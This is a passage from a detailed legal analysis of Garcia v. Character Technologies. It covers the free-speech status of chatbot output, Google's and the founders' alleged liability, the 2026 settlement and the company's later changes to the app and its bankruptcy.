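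CDT and EFF also argued that users express themselves through a chatbot. This is easy to accept when someone asks for a polite email to a noisy neighbor. Their harder example is Kevin Roose, the journalist who later broke the story of Sewell's death in The New York Times. Roose was astonished when Microsoft's chatbot told him it had secret desires. CDT and EFF said the chatbot was following instructions he had given without noticing, so its output reflected what he wanted to create. That is a very broad idea of expression. Applied to Sewell, it would make the Character's replies partly his own speech, including the ones that shocked his family.

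CDT and EFF's best argument is that the right to receive information does not depend on whether the producer has any rights, or even on whether the information is "inherently 'expressive'". If they are correct, Conway's reasoning has a gap. She let the company argue on behalf of listeners, but then tested the output by asking whether a human had made an expressive choice, which is a question about speakers. Garcia's lawyers argued that listeners' rights depend on a human speaker, but Conway did not say whether she agreed. An appeals court would probably have had to decide that point first.

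Both briefs warned about what governments might do if LLM output had no protection. FIRE asked whether officials could stop chatbots from criticizing them, or make chatbots omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War. CDT and EFF imagined a ban on chatbots writing wedding vows for same-sex couples. These would be serious dangers if courts held that no LLM output is ever speech, but Conway's ruling was not that broad. A court could strike down these laws without protecting Character Technologies, because each law would target particular ideas that people want to express or read, whereas Garcia relied mostly on general rules about negligence and defective products.

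FIRE replies that damages can suppress speech as effectively as a ban. That is true, and it is why courts decided cases like *Zamora* as they did. It is harder to say whether the fear of damages would discourage valuable speech or only make companies take better care of suicidal children, and the answer probably depends on the claim. A duty to show a crisis hotline would burden adult users very little, but a duty to remove all mention of suicide would rule out a great deal of fiction.

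### The refused appeal

Character Technologies and Google asked Conway to let them appeal immediately to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology industry groups, filed a proposed brief supporting Google's request. FIRE, CDT and EFF supported Character Technologies' request.

FIRE argued that the case was ideal for an early appeal because the question of whether LLM output is speech was purely legal and a ruling for the company might end the suit. It also stressed that the first decisions about a new technology are influential, citing *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an early ruling on Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. Hundreds of courts later followed *Zeran*'s reasoning.

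According to Mealey's report *Family* (2025), Garcia's side responded that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but would do little to move the case along. This was legally sound, because an early appeal has to speed up the case itself, however interesting the question is.

Before ruling on whether to allow the appeal, Conway refused four requests from outside groups in early July 2025 to file amicus briefs, which she considered unhelpful to that decision (Mealey's, *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025). The four almost certainly included the requests from FIRE and from CDT and EFF, so her refusal of the appeal was not a response to their arguments.

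She then refused to allow the appeal. According to MLex, two of her reasons were that the case would continue even if the Eleventh Circuit reversed her and that the appeals judges could not review her ruling without analyzing Garcia's factual allegations.

The first reason is plausible, although the company had argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Even if the court had ruled that the output is speech, Garcia's fallback arguments about obscenity, age checks and the level of scrutiny would have remained. The second reason is consistent with the May order. If protection depends on how a Character's replies are expressive, a court needs to know how people shaped the LLM that produced them. The disadvantage is that the defendants had to keep litigating without knowing whether the Constitution protected them from the suit. They settled six months later, and the Eleventh Circuit never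 considered the question.

### Why Section 230 was not decided

Many lawsuits against internet companies fail because of Section 230, but Conway did not rule on it in May 2025. She described the defendants' main arguments as the First Amendment and the claim that Character.AI was not a product, and she did not list Section 230 among their defenses.

The law protects a company from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides, unless the company is at least partly responsible for creating it. Garcia's lawyers drafted the complaint with this in mind, alleging that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every Character, and that even a Character made by a user relied mainly on Character.AI's programming and training data. Character.AI's guide also described the LLM as the source of the replies, so the company would have had difficulty arguing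 that another user had written them.

There was already some reason to doubt that Section 230 covers text written by AI. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute would not protect a company whose AI generated new content, such as poetry. His remark was not a ruling, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

Character Technologies might still have used Section 230 as a defense for small parts of the case. A user who created a Character could write its opening line, and if Garcia had sued over that line, the company could have argued that the user wrote it. But the most important messages were the chatbot's replies, and the defense looked weak for those.

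The wording of Section 230 also helps explain how Garcia's lawyers could blame the company for the messages while denying that the messages were speech. The law's test is who was responsible for creating information, and a company can be responsible for text that nobody intended, just as a factory is responsible for a faulty part that no employee meant to make.

### Other rulings on AI output

Courts had already begun to take different approaches before Conway's order. In April 2025, a federal court in Illinois ruled in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, where the plaintiffs blamed video game companies for harmful designs. The judge held that the First Amendment applied because humans had developed the algorithms, which generated "words and images its human creators intended". An LLM's developers intend its replies only in a general sense, so a judge could accept *Angelilli* and still side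 with Garcia.

Another part of *Angelilli* is harder to reconcile with Conway's order. The plaintiffs said the companies could fix the harmful features without changing any content. The judge was unconvinced, and compared this to telling authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers because moving a chapter heading doesn't change the words. Garcia made a similar argument about Character.AI's design, and Conway largely accepted it when she separated the app's design from the ideas it expressed.

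*Walters v. OpenAI* was a Georgia defamation suit over a false statement ChatGPT made about a radio host. A state judge ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, two days before Conway's order was filed. The judge applied the constitutional limits on defamation suits to ChatGPT's output, including the rule that a public figure must prove the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* (2025), a law firm's summary, contrasts Conway's skepticism with a Georgia ruling, probably *Walters*, that suggested AI output could be expressive speech.

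FIRE went further, arguing from defamation law that if LLM output is not speech, it cannot defame anyone, because defamation requires a false statement. But a court could find that a chatbot's words damaged someone's reputation without deciding that a human had expressed anything through them. *Walters* therefore shows how one judge treated chatbot output, but it does not settle the question Conway left open.

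FIRE also cited *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal court in 2024 blocked a California law against distributing deceptive AI-made images and recordings of election candidates. That case is less similar to Garcia's because a person who makes and posts a fake video has chosen what to show the public, whatever software they used. Nobody made a comparable choice about the Daenerys Character's last reply to Sewell.

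## How the suit reached Google and the founders

All the defendants relied on the First Amendment, but Google and the two founders also raised separate defenses. Google said it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, lived in California and said a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

Keeping Google and the founders in the case mattered to Garcia partly because they had money, and she might have struggled to collect damages from Character Technologies alone. The company was running at a loss when she sued, and two years later it was bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

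### From LaMDA to Character.AI

The case against Google starts with LaMDA, the chatbot De Freitas's team developed there. Google trained it on human dialogue and stories to hold open-ended conversations. According to Garcia's first complaint, De Freitas and Shazeer tried to persuade Google to build their chatbot into Google Assistant. Google considered a public demonstration but decided against it. Her lawyers cited a Wall Street Journal report that Google executives had turned the two men down several times, at least once because the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Fortune (2025) likewise says only that Google "reportedly" refused to release the chatbot.

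Google had received a specific warning by then. Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google from 2018 to 2020, described it in a sworn declaration that Garcia attached to her Senate testimony. In 2020 Gebru and seven co-authors wrote a paper about the risks of very large language models, warning that applications meant to "believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms". Gebru says that Google asked her to take her name off the paper and fired her that December. Her declaration is good evidence that people at Google knew of the warning, but not that they agreed with it.

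Garcia's lawyers quote Shazeer as saying that he could not "do anything fun" with LLMs at Google and wanted to "maximally accelerate" the technology. They say he made these remarks before leaving Google, but the interview they cite dates from September 2023. On another podcast that year, he described his new company's attitude as "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can."

In 2025 his lawyers told the court that safety concerns and Google's policies had nothing to do with his decision to leave. That claim is hard to reconcile with his remarks if Google was slow because of safety worries, but he may have cared only about the delay, not the reasons for it.

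The founders set up Character Technologies in November 2021. Garcia's lawyers made three further allegations about Google's part in this, all "on information and belief":

- Google and the founders understood that the two men would have to leave in order to get around Google's policies.
- The founders invented the model behind Character.AI at Google and first built it there.
- Google contributed money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology to the app.

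Shazeer contradicted the second allegation, and part of the third, in a sworn declaration in August 2025. He said that the company developed a new LLM after its founding, and that this LLM drew on research he had published while at Google but contained none of Google's trade secrets, proprietary code or proprietary data. Shazeer had an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim was specific enough that experts could have checked it against the two companies' code, and the unredacted parts of the parents' reply do not dispute it.

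### The cloud contract and the $2.7 billion deal

According to Shazeer, Character Technologies got most of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023. Its early money came mainly from outside investors, who put in about $43 million in late 2021 and $150 million in March 2023. Garcia's lawyers describe the combined $193 million as a single round of funding.

In May 2023 the company signed a contract with Google Cloud, which rents out computing power. Google supplied the specialized chips that ran the LLM and received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can turn into shares. Shazeer confirmed the contract under oath, and Conway cited Google's own motion as the source for the note in her May 2025 order.

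The convertible note gave Google more reason than an ordinary supplier would have to want Character Technologies to grow. After the ruling, Google said it neither owned the company nor held a stake in it, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. That is consistent with the note, since a lender owns no shares until it converts the loan, and Google had given up the note in 2024.

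Google hired the founders and several other key employees as part of the $2.7 billion deal that Character Technologies announced on 2 August 2024. Google's license to the LLM was "non-exclusive", but the defendants told Conway that nobody else had one. Character Technologies bought back all its outstanding shares, including Shazeer's. Garcia's lawyers alleged, on information and belief, that he received between $750 million and $1 billion. The amount is redacted in the later court papers. Shazeer has since left Google for OpenAI, according to Harrison Dupré.

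Garcia's lawyers compared the deal with Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection AI and Amazon's with Adept AI. In each, a large company hired a startup's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the startup. The lawyers suggested that the purpose was probably to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and said Google had left behind "a shell of a company" with 18 months of financing.

The deal came five months after Sewell died, so it could not have contributed to his death. It matters mainly as possible evidence of Google's earlier relationship with the founders. Garcia's side argued that the founders had left to build something too risky to carry Google's name, and that Google could take it back once it had succeeded.

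There is little evidence for such a plan. Shazeer swore that he first considered returning to Google in about November 2023, and that he also met with Meta, OpenAI and xAI before choosing it. Garcia's complaint cites news reports from 2024 that Meta and xAI wanted to work with Character.AI. If the founders had arranged in 2021 to bring the technology back to Google, they would have had little reason to talk to its rivals.

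### What the subscription figures show

Garcia's lawyers also used the company's finances to argue that Google valued it for something other than the app's income. By their figures, Character Technologies would have had to charge each of its roughly 139,000 subscribers about $215 a month to cover its running costs of $30 million a month from subscriptions alone. At the actual price of $9.99, it would have needed 3 million subscribers. The lawyers later said the app had nearly 2 million daily users in 2023, including those who didn't pay.

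The lawyers asked how a company like this could be worth about $3 billion. They suggested that the value lay in users' data, especially children's, and in the founders' expertise.

The arithmetic is sound, and errors in the subscriber count would hardly affect it. With five times as many subscribers, the break-even fee would still have been about $43 a month.

The conclusion about data and talent is less certain. Investors often pay for expected future profits, and they valued Character Technologies at $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue. The $30 million probably also included the cost of training new models, which the company could later cut. The losses show that Google wasn't paying for current subscription income, but they don't establish what it was paying for.

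The terms of the deal are better evidence. Google hired the founders and licensed the LLM, but left the app and its subscribers with Character Technologies. This strongly suggests that Google wanted the people and the technology.

The evidence about data is weaker. Character Technologies had used users' conversations to train its model, so Google probably gained some of their value through the model. But no public document shows how much of the price reflected those conversations, or whether children's conversations were worth more than adults'.

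Google could have been eager to hire Shazeer in 2024 even if it had not helped him build the app in 2022. Garcia relied on two legal theories about Google's earlier role to hold it responsible for the app.

### Google as the maker of a component

Under the first theory, Google was liable as the manufacturer of a component. Florida law holds a component maker liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially takes part in integrating it into the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

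Google responded that the complaint identified no proprietary Google component in Character.AI and no substantial role for Google in adding one. A spokesman later told the press that Google had not made "any component part" of the app, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). Google offered the app in its Play Store, but Garcia's lawyers say Sewell downloaded it from Apple's App Store.

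In her order, Conway agreed with Google on one point, that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. She cited *Levine v. Wyeth*, in which a court rejected the argument that drug companies had supplied a component to generic manufacturers who copied the companies' labels.

But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the founders developed Character.AI "on Google's architecture". She alleged that the LLM was defective because its human-like manner led Sewell to read too much into its replies. On Google's role in integrating the technology, Conway pointed to the cloud contract. According to the amended complaint, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. Conway contrasted this with *Bearint v. Johnson Controls*, in which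 designing car seats together with the carmaker was not enough. She ruled that Garcia's allegations were sufficient.

Her reasoning combines two different contributions, the LLM and the computing power. An LLM is clearly a component of a chatbot app, because it writes the replies. Computing power is more like a factory's electricity, which is essential but doesn't affect the design of the goods. Garcia would have needed evidence that Google's engineers helped shape how the LLM worked in the app, not just that Google rented out the chips to run it.

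Shazeer's declaration, if accurate, would have damaged both parts of the theory. He said that the LLM contained no proprietary Google code and that the app ran mostly on other companies' computers for its first months. Sewell allegedly began using the app in April 2023, before the Google contract, although the contract covered most of his time on it. Conway could not consider the declaration in May 2025 because Shazeer did not sign it until August.

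### Aiding and abetting

The second theory was that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia had to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong, that Google actually knew of it, and that Google gave substantial assistance. Google said it had neither the knowledge nor the involvement because it was only an investor and service provider.

Google also argued that nobody can aid and abet a product liability violation, because a manufacturer can be strictly liable without knowing of any defect. Conway rejected this in a footnote, reasoning that Garcia could still try to prove that Google knew of a defect, even though she might not need to prove that the manufacturer did.

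Carelessness or even recklessness in failing to find out does not amount to actual knowledge. Many of the cases Conway cited involve banks whose customers committed fraud. A bank that ignores suspicious transactions does not necessarily know about the fraud. But in *Perlman v. Wells Fargo*, the plaintiff alleged that the bank's fraud investigator had examined the accounts of someone running a Ponzi scheme and quickly noticed unusual activity. An appeals court held that this could support an inference of actual knowledge.

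Conway thought the allegations against Google were similar. Its employees had studied the dangers of its models, and internal reports had allegedly revealed LaMDA's defects.

A weakness of the comparison is that Wells Fargo had investigated the fraudster's own accounts, while Google's reports were about its model LaMDA. The reports show what Google knew about Character.AI only if the app was built on LaMDA or had the same faults.

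Some evidence supports the claim of shared faults. In June 2022, according to Gebru, Google put the engineer Blake Lemoine on leave after he said publicly that he believed LaMDA was sentient. Google therefore knew, almost a year before the cloud contract, that one of its own engineers could come to believe a chatbot was conscious. That is close to the defect Garcia alleged, but it does not establish that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. To show that, her lawyers would have needed records of what Google learned about the app itself, perhaps from its checks before it accepted the convertible note.

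Courts decide whether help was substantial assistance by considering its nature and amount, how long it lasted, the relationship between the parties, the helper's state of mind, and whether the helper was present. Routine business services do not count.

The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies. The group had used the same services as everyone else, and the companies' algorithms had recommended its posts like any other content.

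Conway found Google's help to Character Technologies different because, she wrote, Google offered its cloud services only to highly sophisticated customers and adapted them to the company's needs. She also noted the alleged length and scale of the help and the two companies' close relationship.

The sophistication of Google's customers is not a very convincing distinction, because banks also negotiate individual contracts with large businesses, and this is still routine. Shazeer said the contract followed a competitive process involving another provider, which makes it look more like an ordinary purchase, though the convertible note weakens that impression.

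A better distinction from *Taamneh* is how closely each defendant was connected to the harm. The platforms in that case had little to do with the particular attack, but if Google's chips ran the LLM from May 2023, they probably helped generate most of the messages Sewell received.

Google also objected that five of the eight claims against it treated all the defendants as one. Conway conceded that the complaint was "not a model of clarity", but found that it gave each defendant adequate notice. In July 2025 Garcia's lawyers added more detail about Google's alleged aiding and abetting to their second amended complaint, according to MLex.

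By then, Conway had dismissed the claims against Alphabet without prejudice, so Garcia could bring them again.

### The court's power over the founders

A court can generally decide a claim against a defendant only if the defendant has some connection to the court's state. Florida's long-arm statute and the US Constitution's guarantee of due process both limit claims against out-of-state defendants. Shazeer swore that he had never lived or done business in Florida. Garcia's lawyers conceded that neither the statute nor the Constitution gave the court power over the founders directly.

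Instead they argued that the company was the founders' alter ego, meaning that it had no real existence apart from them. If so, a court with power over the company also had power over them. Under Florida law, Garcia had to show that:

1. the founders dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence
2. they used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose
3. this misuse of the corporate form caused the injury.

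Owning and running a company is not enough, because people form corporations precisely to limit their own liability.

The founders first asked Conway to dismiss them in January 2025. Shazeer said he could not be personally liable for harm from the company's services. De Freitas suggested that Garcia had sued him in a "misguided 'kitchen sink' effort", according to Law360. In March they told the court in the related Texas case that they had no ties to Texas either, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025).

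Conway noted in her May order that Garcia's amended complaint never used the phrase "alter-ego", but she found allegations in it that "conceivably could support" the theory. Garcia alleged that the founders controlled the company, wrote much of its code themselves, formed it to bypass Google's safety rules and left a shell behind. The founders did not address the theory in their sworn statements because, they said, they had not realized Garcia was relying on it.

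Conway therefore denied the founders' motions. She gave Garcia's side 90 days to gather evidence about jurisdiction, after which the founders could try again. Tech Justice Law announced that the founders "must also remain defendants", which makes the ruling sound more final than it was.

Garcia's lawyers sent Shazeer written requests on 28 May, and he had handed over about 430 documents by 19 August. Both founders renewed their motions that day, denying that they were alter egos of the company, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders argue they don't belong in Florida lawsuit over teen's suicide* (2025). Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025) describes their argument that there was no reason to "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding a company's separate legal existence.

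Sewell's father joined the suit in July, and on 8 September both parents opposed Shazeer's motion. Both sides' papers are among the documents Garcia gave the Senate, but the parents' brief is heavily redacted where it draws on the founders' testimony.

Shazeer's lawyers first argued that the alter-ego theory applies only when the company is resident in Florida, and Character Technologies was a Delaware corporation based in California. Several federal trial judges in Florida had taken that view. The parents said the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court above Conway, had applied the theory to the shareholder of an out-of-state company in a 2021 decision. If they read it correctly, that decision would outweigh the trial judges' rulings.

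To show that Shazeer controlled the company, the parents described him as its founder, chief executive, chairman, sole director and majority shareholder. Shazeer replied that the company had regular board meetings, outside accountants, its own payroll and offices leased in its own name. It had about 150 employees by the time he left. He also swore that he became a minority shareholder when the March 2023 funding closed. If that is right, he did not own a majority of the company at any time while Sewell was using the app. The public version of the parents' brief does not give a date for his majority ownership.

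The parents would probably have had more trouble proving an improper purpose. They argued that Shazeer formed the company to escape Google's safeguards, and his remarks about launching quickly partly support this. But an employer's internal policy is not a law, and Florida courts usually look for fraud, evasion of a statute or something similar. Shazeer's lawyers argued that even starting a company to make an unsafe product would not meet this test.

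The parents' answer on causation also addressed only part of the test. They relied on Sewell's last messages to show that the app contributed to his death, but they had to show that misuse of the corporate form caused the harm as well. An unsafe app could have harmed him in the same way if a conventional company had released it.

The parents also argued, without relying on the alter-ego test, that Shazeer had directed a dangerous product into Florida. A court can sometimes hear a case against a company officer who personally directs wrongdoing at people in its state. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court let a California court hear a libel case against two Florida journalists over an article about a California actress. But Shazeer had launched Character.AI nationwide, and in the public parts of their brief, the parents cite nothing he aimed at Florida in particular. The argument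 is also hard to reconcile with their lawyers' earlier concession that the court had no direct power over him.

On 15 September 2025 the court allowed the founders to file replies, according to Mealey's *Character Technologies Defendants Belong In Florida Court, Family Says* (2025). No ruling on the renewed motions was reported before the parties announced their settlement in January 2026. If the founders had won the motions, they would have left the Florida case without a decision on whether they were at fault, and Garcia could have tried to sue them in California.

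## From the May 2025 order to the January 2026 settlement

While the founders contested the court's power over them, the rest of the case moved toward trial. When a judge denies a motion to dismiss, the defendants normally have to answer the complaint by admitting or denying each allegation. Character Technologies and Google first sought an early appeal. Before Conway refused the request, Garcia's lawyers filed a new complaint, which gave the defendants new allegations to answer.

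In June 2025 a judge withdrew from the case. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, a page of dated summaries, explains that he had been a shareholder in the law firm Gunster. A lawyer at Munger, Tolles & Olson said the two had discussed the case in 2024, before he became a judge. Conway stayed on, and the judge who withdrew was probably a magistrate judge, who handles discovery disputes and other preliminary matters for the district judge. The case number also suggests this, because Conway's initials stay in it throughout while the letters after them change.

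The second amended complaint, filed on 1 July 2025, was 112 pages long without its exhibits. It added Sewell's father as a plaintiff and dropped Alphabet as a defendant. It also dropped the claims Conway had dismissed and others that the two sides had agreed to withdraw, leaving ten claims, seven of them against Shazeer. The new detail was about Google and the app's technology. In a motion that Garcia attached to her Senate testimony, Shazeer's lawyers pointed out that the allegations against him had not changed.

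### Discovery and the sealed messages

The court had set a discovery deadline of 4 May 2026. By 8 September 2025 Garcia's lawyers had questioned both founders under oath, but the lawyers told the court that discovery was "far from complete". After the deadline, the two sides would still have had to argue about expert witnesses and probably summary judgment, in which a judge decides claims without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. A trial was therefore unlikely before the second half of 2026.

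The discovery dispute that drew the most attention was over Sewell's last messages, which Character Technologies had withheld from his mother as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and a 14-year-old's messages fit that definition poorly. The company may have had a better argument for withholding other material in the same files, such as internal labels or data about how the system worked. If so, it could have removed that material and let Garcia read the messages.

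In her testimony, Garcia asked Congress to prevent companies from using trade-secret claims to withhold children's data from their parents. No judge is known to have ruled on the company's claim before the case ended.

The founders' motions were also unresolved. Law360 reported on 5 December 2025 that Garcia was still opposing one of them, and the parties announced their settlement a month later.

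### The filing of 7 January 2026

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims". In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides negotiate but cannot impose a result. According to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, the agreement covered Character Technologies, its founders Shazeer and De Freitas, and Google. These were all the remaining defendants. The founders had argued that they should not be sued in Florida.

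The settlement terms are undisclosed, and the filings contain no admission of liability, as Fortune (2026) noted. Nothing public shows how much the defendants agreed to pay, how they divided the cost, or whether Character Technologies promised to change the app. Spokespeople for Character Technologies and Google declined to comment, as did Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center.

The defendants settled four other family cases at the same time:

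- ***A.F. v. Character Technologies*** was the Texas suit of December 2024. A mother from East Texas, in anonymous testimony that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published, said the company had endangered her son's physical and mental health.
- ***Montoya v. Character Technologies*** began on 15 September 2025, by the date in Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025). The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, sued over her suicide in November 2023.
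- ***E.S. v. Character Technologies***, also in Colorado, was another family's suit from the same week, over alleged harm to a child who survived.
- ***P.J. v. Character Technologies*** was the New York case, which Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025) dates to 16 September 2025. It too concerned a child who survived.

The last three suits settled less than four months after they were filed. They had probably produced little evidence of their own by then, so the defendants settled them largely because of the older cases and the May 2025 order.

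### Whether Conway paused the case or dismissed it

News reports differed on the status of the case. The Verge Today's *Characterai google teen suicide settlement* said the parties had asked the court to pause it while they finished the agreement. Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) said the judge had dismissed it, and Legal Newsline said Conway did so in an order issued on 7 January.

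Both accounts can be true, because one describes what the parties requested and the other describes what the judge did. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida confirmed the dismissal in an order dated 11 June 2026. It wrote that the parties had given notice of their settlement on 7 January and that the court had "dismissed and closed the case".

The dismissal was conditional, and JURIST reported that the parties had 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case. That period ended around 7 April. On 10 April the court extended their deadline to reopen the case or request a "stipulated final order or judgment", meaning one whose wording both sides had agreed on.

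The June order mentions this extension but not the new deadline or any final judgment. A conditional dismissal normally becomes final if nobody asks to reopen the case before the deadline. That is probably what happened here, but the public reports don't confirm it.

The delay could have mattered to the family, because Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. If the company still owed them money then, they would have had to claim it alongside its other creditors. Any share Google agreed to pay would have been safer.

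### The dispute over legal fees

The June order was mainly about lawyers' fees. In February 2026 an Orlando firm, Newsome Law, filed a charging lien, a lawyer's claim on money that a client recovers. The firm wanted part of the fees from the settlement and complained that the other lawyers had not kept it informed about the deal, according to Law360.

Newsome Law based its claim on the work of Amy Judkins, a lawyer. It told the court that she was its salaried employee in early 2025, when she signed an agreement with Sewell's parents that entitled their lawyers to a percentage of any verdict or settlement. The court ordered the firm to produce the documents. The firm's records showed that Judkins did not join until 1 April 2025, after working for a related firm with the same majority owner, and it never produced an agreement with her signature. The court called the firm's account "demonstrably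 untrue" and struck the lien.

The family very probably received or expected a payment from the settlement, because a law firm would be unlikely to fight for a percentage of an agreement that involved no money. The order does not indicate the amount.

### Whether a judge had to approve the settlement

Associated Press (2026) reported that judges still had to approve the agreements in all the cases. Florida law probably did not require judicial approval in Garcia's case.

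Under Florida's Wrongful Death Act, a court must approve the settlement of a pending suit if a survivor objects or if the settlement affects a survivor who is a minor or legally incompetent. A dead child's parents count as survivors under the Act, but a brother counts only if he depended on the child for support or services.

Sewell would have been 16 in January 2026, so both of his younger brothers were still minors. But a 14-year-old rarely supports his brothers, and nothing public suggests that Sewell did. Both parents were plaintiffs by then, so neither was likely to object. If the agreement set money aside for the brothers, a careful lawyer might still have asked a judge to approve it.

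The Associated Press was more likely right about the other cases. Courts generally review a settlement of a living child's claim because the child is too young to agree to it, and at least three of the other four suits involved children who had survived.

### What the settlement ended and what it left standing

The settlement ended discovery four months before the deadline. The case would not go to trial, and the Eleventh Circuit would not review Conway's rulings on speech and product liability. Records the defendants had marked confidential would probably stay private, since courts usually release such records only when they become evidence or when someone successfully challenges their confidentiality.

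Garcia had also asked for an injunction, a court order that would have forced the defendants to change how they ran the app and used children's data. Conway never decided that request. An injunction is normally public, and a judge can punish a company that disobeys it. The defendants may have made similar promises in the settlement, but outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping promises they haven't seen, and usually only the parties can enforce a settlement.

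The May 2025 order remained persuasive authority after the settlement, which means other judges may follow it if they find it convincing. Even another judge in the same Florida court could disagree with Conway.

Other families also couldn't use the order to stop Character Technologies from making the same arguments again. That generally requires a final decision on the issue, and Conway had decided only that Garcia's allegations were enough for the case to continue. Federal rules of evidence barred those families from presenting the settlement to a jury as proof that the company was at fault. The rules exist partly so that defendants can settle one case without weakening their defense in another.

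JURIST called the agreement "a landmark settlement for AI-related harm cases". It set no legal precedent, but it may have had more effect in practice, because other families' lawyers could see that Google and Character.AI had chosen to settle such a case after losing most of a motion to dismiss.

JURIST also quoted John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University who opposes strict liability for AI. He argues that courts see the harm in the case before them but not the benefits an AI system brings to everyone else, so holding its maker liable without fault could discourage useful technology. He calls the belief that judges can weigh these harms and benefits "epistemological arrogance".

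McGinnis's argument is strongest for systems with large benefits that are hard to see, such as software that prevents accidents. Character.AI's benefits were mostly entertainment and companionship, and a jury could have heard evidence about both. The argument also does not apply to Garcia's negligence claims. The case settled before either side had to test it.

### Why the two sides may have settled

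The parties did not explain why they settled, so their reasons are a matter of inference.

Garcia's case was sympathetic but carried serious legal risks. Her lawyers would have had to prove that the app caused her son's death, with little research on chatbots and suicide and much of the evidence ambiguous. Even if she had won, the defendants could have appealed on free-speech grounds, and she might have lost the verdict years later. The founders might have avoided trial in Florida. Character.AI was losing money, so a long case also raised the risk that it would be unable to pay.

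A trial would have been hard on the family too, and Garcia, as a lawyer, knew what cross-examination would involve. Lawyers would have read Sewell's sexual messages and journal aloud, and the defense would very likely have asked his parents about the gun, the phone and how closely they had watched what he did online.

The defendants had at least as much to fear. Jurors would have seen a Character tell a 14-year-old "please do my sweet king" shortly before he shot himself, and they would have remembered it whatever the judge told them about causation. The last months of discovery could also have produced damaging internal records. The parents' September brief already cited the founders' testimony about what they knew of the risks, though those passages are redacted in the public version.

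Character Technologies also risked an order to delete its LLM. It had less to lose than a year earlier by agreeing to changes for teenagers, because it had already barred users under 18 from open-ended chat.

Google's interests were different because it also sold cloud services and its own chatbots. An Eleventh Circuit ruling that chatbot output is not protected speech, or that a cloud provider can be liable for a customer's app, would have bound the federal trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Citing news reports, Garcia's side also told the court that the Department of Justice was conducting an antitrust investigation into the $2.7 billion deal. Google therefore had another reason to keep the deal's details out of a public trial.

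All the defendants gained by settling the five cases together, because the same law firm represented the families and could have used testimony from one case in the others. If the defendants had settled only with Garcia, her lawyers could still have pursued similar evidence in Texas or Colorado.

The timing of the settlement is only weak evidence of a wish to avoid the end of discovery. Federal courts in Florida routinely send civil cases to mediation before trial, and many cases settle at about this stage simply because both sides have learned enough to estimate what the case is worth.

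### What the families said afterward

Nearly a week after the filing, Character Technologies and the Social Media Victims Law Center released a joint statement describing a "comprehensive settlement in principle" of the families' claims over alleged injuries to minors. According to Legal Newsline, they credited the company with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety over the past year and encouraged other technology companies to adopt similar standards. They also said that the families and the company would keep working together "in the months and years to come".

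The tone had changed sharply since September 2025. That month, the plaintiffs in one of the new lawsuits accused the app's programmers of designing it to abuse children and said the programmers had "walked away a billion dollars richer" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children*, 2025). That same week, Garcia told the senators that the companies had treated her son's life as "collateral damage". The families may have come to think better of Character Technologies after it restricted teenagers' access. But the two sides wrote the January statement together while finishing a settlement, so it is poor evidence of what either privately believed.

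According to the passages Legal Newsline quotes, the families as a group will continue their "education and advocacy efforts". Garcia had begun that work well before the settlement. She had asked the senators for measures Congress could take without a verdict in her case: protecting state product liability law, prohibiting romantic chatbot output for children, and requiring age checks and safety testing.

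## Character Technologies after the suit: app changes, state action and bankruptcy

While Garcia's suit was pending, Character Technologies changed Character.AI several times, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from chatting freely with Characters. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, nine months after the settlement, and state officials then disputed who could buy its users' private chats.

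### Changes to the app

In the week Garcia sued, Character Technologies published a list of safety measures and linked to it in a message saying the company was heartbroken by the loss of "one of our users". That message was the closest the company came to connecting any change to Sewell's death.

One measure was already running, a pop-up that pointed users to a national crisis line when they typed certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. Roose reported that the app had no such pop-up when Sewell died. The company also promised to make sexual or suggestive replies less likely for minors, remind users more clearly that a Character is not a real person, and notify them after an hour-long session.

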